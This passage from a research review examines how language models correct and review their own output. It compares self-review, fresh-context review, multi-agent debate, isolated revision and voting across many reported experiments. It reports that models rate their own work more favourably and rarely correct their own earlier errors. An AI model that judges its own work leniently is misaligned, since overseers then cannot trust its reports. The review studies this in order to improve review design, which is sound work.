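where *A*<sub>own</sub> is the share of questions on which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own output, and *A*<sub>user</sub> is the same share when the error is in the user's message. Zero means that the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own output. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message and 42.7% of errors in its own output, a blind spot of about 57%.

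Dividing by *A*<sub>user</sub> is meant to separate two reasons for failure. A model that can't fix an error anywhere may lack the necessary knowledge. That explanation is much less likely if the model fixes the same error in the user's message but not in its own output.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode switched off, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with one planted mistake each, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

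| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own output | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own output, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The middle row shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Tsui used no new instance and left the wrong answer in the model's own turn. On these tasks, adding a single word to the old context was thus nearly as effective as a fresh context at getting the model to use what it knows.

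Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common training sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no correction words, whereas in two large sets written by reasoning models it contains between 30 and 170. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of the second kind, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. If the explanation is right, the size of the blind spot depends on how a model was trained.

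The experiment never asked the model to review anything, which is an important limitation for a designer of review systems. In the first version, the model was partway through its own reply and could continue or stop. In the second, it had to respond to a message that contained a false statement. The 64.5% therefore measures how often models fail to correct themselves unprompted, while Khullar and colleagues measured how well models judge their work on request. Tsui also notes that the design cannot separate the role attached to the text from its position in the conversation, so he limits the claim to conversational role.

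The effect was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made themselves. Tsui took errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, but it may overstate the effect of moving the errors, since a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds by chance. The low rate is what one would expect if most of these errors came from the models' weights.

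### Whether reasoning helps

Current flagship models generally reason before they answer, so results for models without reasoning may be out of date. Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes slightly negative ones, meaning they recovered better from errors in their own output. Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. After an error in its own output, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" to the version without reasoning raised its rate to 86.8%.

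The results for ratings were less encouraging. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent effect on self-attribution bias. Where longer reasoning seemed to weaken the bias, they suspected it had made the conversation look less like the model's own.

The two findings are compatible. Reasoning models learn to notice mistakes while they work towards an answer, which is close to what Tsui measured. Rating a patch that the model has already reasoned its way to and settled on is a different task. Still, a 2025 result from one model on one task is thin evidence, and neither experiment shows how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026.

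### A single visible answer

The smallest change in this group of experiments was to hide one answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, with the first answer either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also contained invented advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy. The researchers chose that accuracy and whether the advice agreed with the model's first answer.

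Across 2,000 questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it, and its final confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average. With the answer hidden instead, its confidence was almost exactly right.

To test whether Gemma was only copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer, so it was still using the question. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

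Hiding the answer made Gemma more vulnerable to a different bias. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its answer visible and 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden. That was far too often. Suppose a model is 80% confident and hears the opposite answer from an adviser that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

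so it should keep its answer. Under these conditions Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 96%. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, which on a two-way question makes the advice worthless, the threshold was 77%.

When Gemma's answer was hidden from it, an opposing opinion left its confidence about 30 percentage points too low. When the answer was visible, the same opinion left its confidence about 9 points too high, because attachment to the visible answer counteracted the overreaction to criticism. Hiding the answer removed only the attachment, which made the final confidence less accurate.

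This result suggests a risk in passing a critic's objection to a fresh instance. The instance has no earlier answer to defend, but it may give the objection too much weight simply because it is an objection. Applying the result to code or essay review is an extrapolation, because the advice consisted of an answer and an accuracy figure, with no argument for the model to assess. Still, the result is another reason to have the instance give a score before it reads the critique.

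### Whole reviews in old and new sessions

Song's Cross-Context Review is closer to what people do in practice, because it compares complete reviews, but it is less well controlled. Song used the 30 pieces of work described earlier, which contain 150 planted errors, five in each piece. The pieces were Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. The results below come from the corrected second version of the paper, which withdrew several claims from the first.

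Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) with recall *R* (the share of planted errors that the review finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The average review in a fresh session listed 4.5 problems, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. All the F1 scores are therefore low.

| Condition | What the reviewer could read | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
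|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| One same-session review | The production conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original prompt and the work | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | The conversation and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The fresh session ranked first only in run 1. When Song averaged the runs and corrected for multiple comparisons, the fresh session's advantage was statistically significant over the second same-session review (*p* = 0.004), but not over a single same-session review (*p* = 0.26) or a fresh session that had the request (*p* = 0.057). In run 3, the fresh session and the second same-session review were level.

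Song excluded the third run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody can confirm that those findings are unedited model output. Including that run would make all three comparisons significant. The remaining records can't be checked against raw output either, because the session that ran the experiment only transcribed the reviews into files.

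According to Song, the conditions also differed in language, with same-session reviews in Korean and both kinds of fresh-session review in English. English may have helped the fresh sessions if the model reasons better in it. But the program that matched findings to planted errors compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors found in English reviews. The net effect of language is unknown. Song's follow-up describes the languages differently. It reports that in run 1, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews without the request were in English, and reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean.

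The matching program could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem, and it counted a finding as a false alarm if it identified a real defect that Song had not planted. Song did not check the matches by hand.

Even with better records, the comparison would still be confounded, because the fresh session lacked the request as well as the conversation. The closest match is between the single same-session review and the fresh session with the request, since both reviewers could read the request. The fresh session did worse in that comparison, 23.8% against 27.1%. Song didn't test this difference, which could be noise or an effect of language. Either way, it doesn't support the idea that removing the conversation improves a first review.

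The request might also have distracted the reviewers. In the follow-up, withholding it from reviewer models from other developers changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test these differences either, and the gain for Flash fell to 0.9 points when failed sessions were counted as zero.

The design may have made self-review look better than it is. According to the run logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after producing the work. Claude would not have made them while writing, so the production conversation would have contained no reasoning in favour of them. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model rated mistakes it had just made, so a real production conversation might mislead a reviewer more than Song's did.

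If a model has already reviewed its work once in the original conversation, a second review there seems to be a poor use of a call. Its precision was 21.0%, compared with 26.2% for a single same-session review, and its recall was also lower. A new session is probably a better place for the second review, although the evidence comes from one model and one set of planted errors.

### Fresh reviews and second opinions

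These experiments are good evidence that framing can change a model's verdict on a fixed text, but they provide much less evidence about disagreement between instances. Suppose a model rates its patch 8 in the conversation that produced it and 3 in a new context. If the first rating is higher only because of where the patch appeared, a judge would have no opposing arguments to weigh, and the designer would do better to discard the 8 than to arrange a debate.

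Separate instances would be more useful as critics if they found different errors. By the overlap measure in Song's follow-up, two same-session reviews shared 61.8% of the errors they found. The figure was 59.9% for a same-session review and a fresh one, and 52.2% for two fresh reviews. Song saw no clear sign that changing the context changed which errors Claude found. The measure is crude, because overlap also depends on how many errors each review finds, but it suggests that a fresh review finds largely the same errors as a same-session one.

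None of these experiments set a critic against a defender, so they can't show whether a debate would improve on one fresh review. The closest test is *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which added an exchange to Cross-Context Review. A fresh reviewer wrote follow-up questions about the work, a separate session answered them as the author, and the reviewer then reviewed the work again. F1 was 0.073 lower than with a single fresh review. The paper reports that recall rose by 0.08, whereas Song's later summary reports no improvement in recall and 62% more false positives. The scoring may explain some of the fall in F1. If the program again counted every unplanted defect as a false alarm, it would have penalized a reviewer for reporting additional genuine problems it found with the author's help.

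## Experiments that compare debate with revising alone

When a model changes its answer after receiving a critique, the critique may have helped, or the model may have benefited only from a second attempt. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets the second attempt without the critique.

In 2023, debate seemed clearly better than revising alone, because *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), system designers often assume that debate will overcome this limitation.

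Later work narrowed the finding. Kamoi and colleagues broadly agreed with it in their survey, but the blind spot that Tsui measured was small in reasoning models. Experimenters have also begun to compare debate with competing methods that use the same number of instances or answers, and debate has usually looked weaker as a result.

### Ten instances, with and without an exchange

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of ten instances of one model for three rounds. In the first round, every instance answered alone. In the debate condition, each instance then read its own previous answer and the other nine instances' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In isolated self-revision, it read only its own previous answer and could revise it. A third condition replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems, to control for the effect of a longer prompt. The team's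 answer was the most common answer at the end.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and task used 100 questions. Each combination ran three times.

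The table gives the average accuracy of the individual instances after three rounds as well as the accuracy of the vote.

| Task and model | Single first answer | Debate: average instance | Debate: vote | Revising alone: average instance | Revising alone: vote | Tokens per problem (debate / alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 61.0% | 18,240 / 5,396 |
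| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 14.4% | 20.7% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 36.9% | 39.3% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 17,401 / 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 47.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 |

The vote after isolated revision beat the vote after debate in all six comparisons. Debate was significantly worse than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral on both tasks, but the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because Bertalanič and Fortuna treated three runs of each 100-question sample as 300 independent results.

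Debating the actual problem was no more useful than reading reasoning about other problems. Teams that read the unrelated material scored higher than debating teams in five of the six rows, including 63.2% against 58.8% for Qwen on GSM-Hard. The unrelated text was still coherent arithmetic, so instances may have picked up useful methods from it.

Debate used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, mostly because the instances read one another's output. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debating instances read 15,812 tokens and wrote 2,428, while isolated instances read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. When each instance read only two peers, the total fell to 8,251 tokens and accuracy was 59.7%, so most of the reading did not improve accuracy.

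Some of the paper's output token counts look wrong. They are identical for isolated revision and the unrelated-text condition in all six rows, which would be very unlikely if the two were run separately. One set may be a copy or an estimate. Correcting it would probably not change the comparison much, since most of the extra tokens used in debate are input tokens.

In the GSM-Hard rows, an average Qwen instance went from 25.6% to 54.0% by revising without any feedback. This also seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but part of the gain may have come from having more room to work. The first prompt limited the reasoning to four lines, and a single Qwen instance with ten times the output limit and an instruction to check its work scored 43.5% in one response.

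### Why debate weakened the vote

On GSM-Hard, the average Qwen and Llama instance was slightly more accurate after debate than after revising alone. Debate's final answers were still less accurate, because voting improved them less. For Qwen, voting added 2.7 percentage points after debate and 7.0 points after isolated revision. Reading one another's answers had made the instances' errors more correlated.

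Bertalanič and Fortuna trace the losses to three causes. The first is conformity, measured by how often an instance adopted the most common answer among its peers. The highest rate was 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard.

That figure probably includes a lot of agreement that would have occurred anyway. In the unrelated-text condition on MMLU-Hard, the same measure gave about 24–25%, the rate expected by chance with four options, so it seems to count any match with the majority, whether or not the instance changed its answer. Among Qwen instances that never read one another, an average of 81.7% finished with the most common answer. Debate raised this to 90.1%, and that increase of about 8 points is a better guide to the effect of the exchange than the 85.5%. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the increase was larger, from 46.5% to 67.6%.

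The second cause is the abandonment of correct answers, which they measure as

P(wrong in this round | correct in the previous round)

Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its correct answers on GSM-Hard during debate. In the other five cases, the rate was between 6.9% and 21.4%. Qwen abandoned 6.9% of its correct answers on GSM-Hard during debate, but it also abandoned 6.2% when revising alone, so its peers can explain little of the loss.

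Debate between Qwen instances left accuracy on MMLU-Hard roughly unchanged, much as the martingale result would predict. The instances corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of correct ones, which Bertalanič and Fortuna describe as a net improvement. But about 60% of the answers were correct to begin with, so the abandoned answers lowered accuracy by about 7.7 percentage points and the corrections raised it by about 7.6.

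The third cause is that voting can fail to select a correct answer that some instances gave. At least one debating Ministral instance had the right answer to 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but voting produced the right answer for only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. After isolated revision, the gap was 18.7 points. On MMLU-Hard, the gaps were larger after isolated revision than after debate for all three models, reaching 41.7 points for Llama. If ten instances guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so a large gap may only show that the answers vary.

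The first-round answers give better evidence that debate damaged Ministral's results. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at the 100 GSM-Hard cases in which isolated revision succeeded and debate failed. In 56 of those cases, a majority of the debating instances had started with the correct answer.

Even so, Ministral is a poor basis for a general estimate. On MMLU-Hard, debate at first appeared to lower Ministral's score by 26.3 points because output was limited to 350 tokens. The peers' reasoning had led Ministral to write longer answers, and 82.2% of them reached the limit before stating a result. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the difference shrank to 3.3 points. GSM-Hard kept the lower limit. Fewer than 1% of answers there were unreadable, so cut-off answers do not explain the drop to 20.7%, but the limit could still have forced Ministral to shorten its working.

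The result for Qwen on MMLU-Hard also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary. At 0.4, isolated revision beat debate by 6.0 points. At 0.7, isolated revision dropped to 60.0% accuracy and debate scored 61.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### One revising instance is a different method

Isolated revision, the winning method, used ten separate instances and a vote, so its success does not support having one instance play critic, defender and judge in a single conversation. If anything, it supports separation, because the instances did best when they never read one another's output.

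The table allows a rough comparison between one revising instance and a debating team. An average instance that revised alone scored below the debating team's vote in three rows (Qwen and Llama on GSM-Hard, and Llama on MMLU-Hard) and above it in the other three. It would have needed only about a tenth of the tokens that the isolated team used.

A single instance with a longer output limit, which did not have to argue two sides, sometimes did as well as any team. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen reached 66.7% with 619 tokens, matching ten isolated instances that used 6,170. Ministral reached 70.0%, the best result of any method. But on GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 18.7%, below its ordinary first answer. The prompt also differed from those in the other conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

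### Debate compared with independent samples

A simpler alternative to debate is to sample several answers independently and take a vote, without revision. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two methods using 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In the main comparison, three instances of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

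They also tested one instance on its own, with a prompt that asked it to double-check its answer. This is close to ordinary self-critique.

| Task | One instance, double-checking | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
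| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were true) | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate was clearly better than one instance on three of the five tasks, but the results may overstate the weakness of self-checking. Working alone, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 17% on four-option academic questions, where guessing would give 25%, so the scoring program may have failed to read some of its answers.

Debate's advantage disappeared when it was compared with voting. The two methods were level on the first three tasks, and voting won by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. Voting also led on biographies, but that result is harder to interpret because the scorers pooled the claims from nine biographies for voting and from only three for debate. Ferreira and colleagues attribute debate's gains to sampling several answers. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens,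 although both methods produced about the same amount of text.

The exchange corrected more errors than it introduced. Instances moved from wrong to right answers in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, average accuracy was 84.6% before any exchange, 87.2% after one, and about the same after four. A designer who wants an exchange therefore has little reason to run more than one.

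### Transcripts that no longer fit

An earlier version of these results made debate look considerably worse because the scoring program marked empty answers as wrong. Each round of debate adds the other instances' full responses to the prompt, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. When the transcript nearly fills the context window, the model has no room to respond and returns an empty answer.

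This happened to five models that Ferreira and colleagues first ran with context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In debates among seven instances of Qwen3.5-27B, between 93% and 100% of final answers were empty on three of the tasks. Averaged over all models, team sizes and automatically scored tasks, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points. Leaving out the affected runs reduced the deficit to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced it to a negligible 0.06.

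Another fault had the opposite effect, making debate seem to beat voting by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The software was supposed to give reasoning models up to 40,960 tokens for each answer, but it identified these models by name and missed eight, which got only 4,096. Single answers often reached the limit before they were finished, while debating instances could reach a conclusion sooner by reading their peers' responses. With the limit corrected, debate trailed voting by 0.6 points, a difference that could again be due to chance.

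Some of the remaining figures may need the same correction. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions, a vote among nine answers from Qwen3.5-9B scored 61%, while a single instance scored 72%. Voting should not normally lower the score by 11 points, and truncated answers are a plausible explanation.

Both corrections were larger than any average difference that remained between debate and voting. Effects of only a few points are therefore hard to trust in earlier debate experiments that do not report empty or truncated answers. Ferreira and colleagues advise using a context window that holds at least the number of instances times rounds times tokens allowed per turn. Three instances with 40,960 tokens each produced prompts of more than 100,000 tokens by the third round. The million-token windows of some current models make overflow less likely, but designers can check for it directly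 by counting empty answers.

### Does diversity make debate work?

If copies of one model share their blind spots, making the debaters different should help. Ferreira and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

They began with personas, which are descriptions such as "a dread pirate captain" that tell an instance what character to adopt. To measure how varied a set of personas was, they converted each description into the model's internal representation and calculated

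*D* = det(*S*)

where *S* is the table of similarities between every pair of descriptions. *D* is 1 when the descriptions are unrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly the same. For each model, they built 11 teams of three personas, from the least to the most varied.

Even near-identical personas lowered accuracy compared with plain debate, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on commonsense questions. More varied personas recovered some of the loss. On academic questions, the most varied teams scored 2.9 points higher than the least varied. The personas changed how the instances approached the task, but making them more varied did not change how often the instances' first answers differed.

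This is a reason to be cautious about role prompts in general, but it doesn't show whether critic and defender roles are useful. The personas were deliberately eccentric, and most were unrelated to the task. The penalty was also smaller for more capable models. Varying the sampling temperature within a team made no measurable difference.

Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. However, different models can also be combined by voting, without debate. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. Only teams made up entirely of strong models did significantly better with debate, by 0.44 points.

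Bertalanič and Fortuna found one much larger gain from debate. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with isolated revision. But debate scored lower than isolated revision in their other three mixed-team comparisons, and each comparison used only 100 questions. The mixed-team runs may also not be comparable with the main experiment, because a team of Qwen and Llama scored below both the all-Qwen and all-Llama teams even when the instances never read one another's answers.

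### When a stronger judge settles the disagreement

Debate did best against self-critique on a task closer to evaluation. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a character's behaviour in a short story fits the social norms of a particular country. The models could answer yes, no or neither. The stories covered 75 countries, and the prompt included the relevant norm.

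Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters formed 21 pairs. The models in each pair answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, Gemma-2-27B, a model about three times as large, read the exchange and decided. In the self-reflection condition, one model answered, explained its decision and answered again.

Judged debate was more accurate than self-reflection by either member in 20 of the 21 pairs. Ki and colleagues report that both debaters' own final answers were more accurate than their self-reflection in only 9 pairs. However, the published accuracies seem to give a count of 14, so the exchange may have helped the debaters more often than the text suggests.

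The seven models averaged 66.9% accuracy with a single answer and 68.9% with self-reflection. The debaters averaged 71.7% after the exchange, and the judge's decisions raised accuracy to 76.3%. Judged debate thus beat self-reflection by about 7.4 points, 2.8 from the exchange and 4.6 from the judge.

The judge, Gemma-2-27B, contributed most of the gain and was also the best model in the experiment. It scored 79.2% when it answered the questions alone. Judged debate exceeded that in only two pairs, where it reached 79.7%. A designer who already has access to the larger model would usually do better to ask it directly.

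It is less clear whether the debate helped the judge with the stories it had to decide. Both debaters ended with the right answer on 63.7% of stories. Given their average accuracy, exactly one of them must have been right on about another 16%, and the judge's decisions added 12.6 points to the 63.7%. On this rough estimate, the judge chose correctly in 79% of those disputes, almost exactly its accuracy without a debate, so it could have made most of these decisions from its own knowledge. But the disputed stories were probably harder than average, and if so, the debate may have helped. Testing the judge on the same stories without the transcript would show whether it did.

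Ki and colleagues argue that debate mainly improves the debaters, because the judged result was better than both debaters' own answers in only 11 pairs. This is a fair defence of the exchange, since it raised average accuracy more than self-reflection did. But their debaters were different models with different training. An ideal selector that chose the right answer whenever either model had it would have scored 81.9%, so the pairs had complementary knowledge to share, and copies of one model would have less of it.

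### How much depends on the model

Results on legal questions were more mixed. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. Three copies of one model debated, each with a different expert persona. In one version they had to reach a consensus, and in the other they discussed the question and then voted. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, 264 in all.

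| Model | Single answer | Vote among three samples | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Debate hurt the weakest model, helped the two in the middle and made no difference to the strongest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weak models accept one another's mistakes, while the strongest has little left to correct. In one case that debate got right, a single instance had read only the main clause of an article, and a debating instance noticed the exception after it.

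The benefit is probably smaller than it looks. The comparison vote used three samples at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves very little variation for a vote to exploit. Debate also used more calls, and no condition had instances revise alone. The results are therefore clearer evidence of when debate beats a single answer than of when it beats an alternative that uses the same number of calls.

More discussion tended to lower accuracy for Qwen3-8B. In one example, all three instances at first correctly accepted a statement that a creditor who holds property as security pays the costs of managing it unless the contract provides otherwise. One instance then objected that the article in the prompt contained no such exception. It was right about the wording, but its objection led the other two to switch to the wrong answer as well.

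Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that model strength mattered. They had between one and eight copies of a model take turns in a shared conversation. Adding copies did not help models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while models with 70 or 72 billion improved up to a point and then declined. In one test on abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two copies, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. Each subject had only 17 questions, so these scores are rough.

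Stronger models did not reliably do better with debate than when revising alone. In a smaller test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% when revising alone. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard with debate, 87.0% when revising alone and 86.0% with a vote on the first answers. On GSM-Hard, it scored 72.0% with debate and 73.6% when revising alone. With 100 questions per task, differences this small could easily be due to chance. None of these experiments included a frontier model from 2026.

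In the legal experiment, disagreement was useful whether or not debate improved the answer. When mid-strength models voted unanimously, they were right about 70% of the time. When they split, which happened on about a quarter of the questions, they were right 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A split therefore identified cases that a person should check, and forcing the instances to reach a consensus hides that signal.

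## Experiments that compare one context playing all roles with several

Few experiments directly test whether debate among separate instances leads to better judgments than single-instance self-debate, which is simpler to run. The closest ones change other variables at the same time.

### How to build a self-debate

The simplest method is a prompt, such as the one Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) use for multiple-choice questions in *iMAD*. The instance picks an answer and explains it step by step. It then argues against that answer, a step labelled "not optional" in the prompt. Finally, it commits to an answer and states its confidence in both the original answer and the objection.

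A prompt can also ask one model to play several personas who work on a task together, as in Solo Performance Prompting (2023). Fan and colleagues list this method among multi-agent debates, so a method labeled "multi-agent" may not use separate contexts. A third method is to train a model to review competing answers, which takes more work than writing a prompt but gives the model practice at revising its answers.

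Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, give a notation that makes the difference from separate instances precise. Let *x* be the task, *y* the final answer and *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and so on the texts in between, such as a critique and a defence. A single model that writes *T* such texts produces the whole sequence with probability

*p*(*y*, *z* | *x*) = ∏<sub>t</sub> *p*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>t−1</sub>) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>T</sub>)

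Each step depends on everything before it. In a multi-agent system, message *k* is

*m*<sub>k</sub> = *g*<sub>k</sub>(*x*, *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>k−1</sub>)

where *g*<sub>k</sub> determines which instance speaks and which of the earlier messages it receives. If every instance receives everything, the two processes differ only in the instructions and in how the prompt marks who wrote what.

Debates differ in how much of the transcript each participant reads. Li, Yu and colleagues define an adversarial debate in which each side receives the task and its opponent's latest message, and only the judge reads the full transcript. Fan and colleagues use a debate in which both debaters and the judge read everything, including the reasoning and self-critique from the first call.

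### One instance against five designs at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction that one model with the full context does at least as well as several that pass messages to each other. They used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require chaining several facts together. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens, meaning text written while reasoning, without the prompts and final answers. The single instance could spend the whole budget in one call. Five multi-agent designs had to divide it:

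- a chain of instances that each carry out one step of a plan
- instances that solve separate subtasks in parallel
- instances with different roles, including a sceptic
- a debate
- several independent answers, from which a judge picks one

In the debate, two instances each answered the question, criticised the other's answer and offered a better one. A judge then chose between the results. The single instance was told to think step by step and answer, but not to debate. A variant with longer thinking also had to identify ambiguities in the question, propose at least two interpretations and choose one. This was the closest the experiment came to self-debate, although it concerned what the question meant rather than whether an answer was right.

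Averaged over all models and both question sets, debate led 37.0% to 29.0% at the lowest budget, 100 tokens. The single instance led at every higher budget, including 1,000 tokens (41.8% to 38.8%) and 10,000 tokens (42.6% to 42.0%). These averages hide a difference between the open models and Gemini, so the table shows them separately. Each figure in the table is the mean of four results, from two models on two question sets.

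| Thinking-token budget | Open models: single | Open models: longer thinking | Open models: debate | Gemini: single | Gemini: longer thinking | Gemini: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.3% | 27.4% | 28.4% | 31.8% | 40.1% | 45.6% |
| 500 | 32.5% | 31.0% | 28.7% | 45.5% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 34.2% | 32.9% | 29.1% | 49.4% | 46.6% | 48.4% |
| 2,000 | 34.8% | 33.7% | 31.1% | 49.5% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
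| 5,000 | 35.1% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 50.2% | 51.3% | 51.9% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 33.8% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 51.1% | 51.8% |

The open models at 500 tokens give the fairest comparison, because both methods used most of their budget there. The single instance averaged between 412 and 495 tokens and debate about 500, and the single instance scored almost 4 points higher. At higher budgets, the single instance tended to stop early. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, it used between 724 and 1,462, while debate used between 2,496 and 4,465 and still scored 3 points lower.

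Gemini's thinking budgets were much less reliable; Google's setting is a guide rather than a hard limit. With a budget of 100 tokens, debate on Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than 300 reported thinking tokens, compared with 84 for the single instance. On FRAMES, debate scored 64.9% and the single instance 36.8%. Debate splits its budget among several calls, so each share may have fallen below the model's minimum.

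The reported counts are questionable too. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES at this budget, they were similar for the two methods, 79 for debate and 89 for the single instance, but debate's visible reasoning was more than four times as long. At 10,000 tokens the discrepancy was reversed. On MuSiQue, the reported count for a single Flash instance was 1,687 tokens, but its visible reasoning came to about 359. Because neither measure of actual use is dependable, Tran and Kiela compare the methods by requested token budget.

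This cannot explain debate's lead at 100 tokens on the open models, because those models kept to the limit. But the lead was only about 2 points, and 100 tokens leave little room for reasoning under any method. Debate also gets some extra text, because the instances' answers do not count toward the thinking budget.

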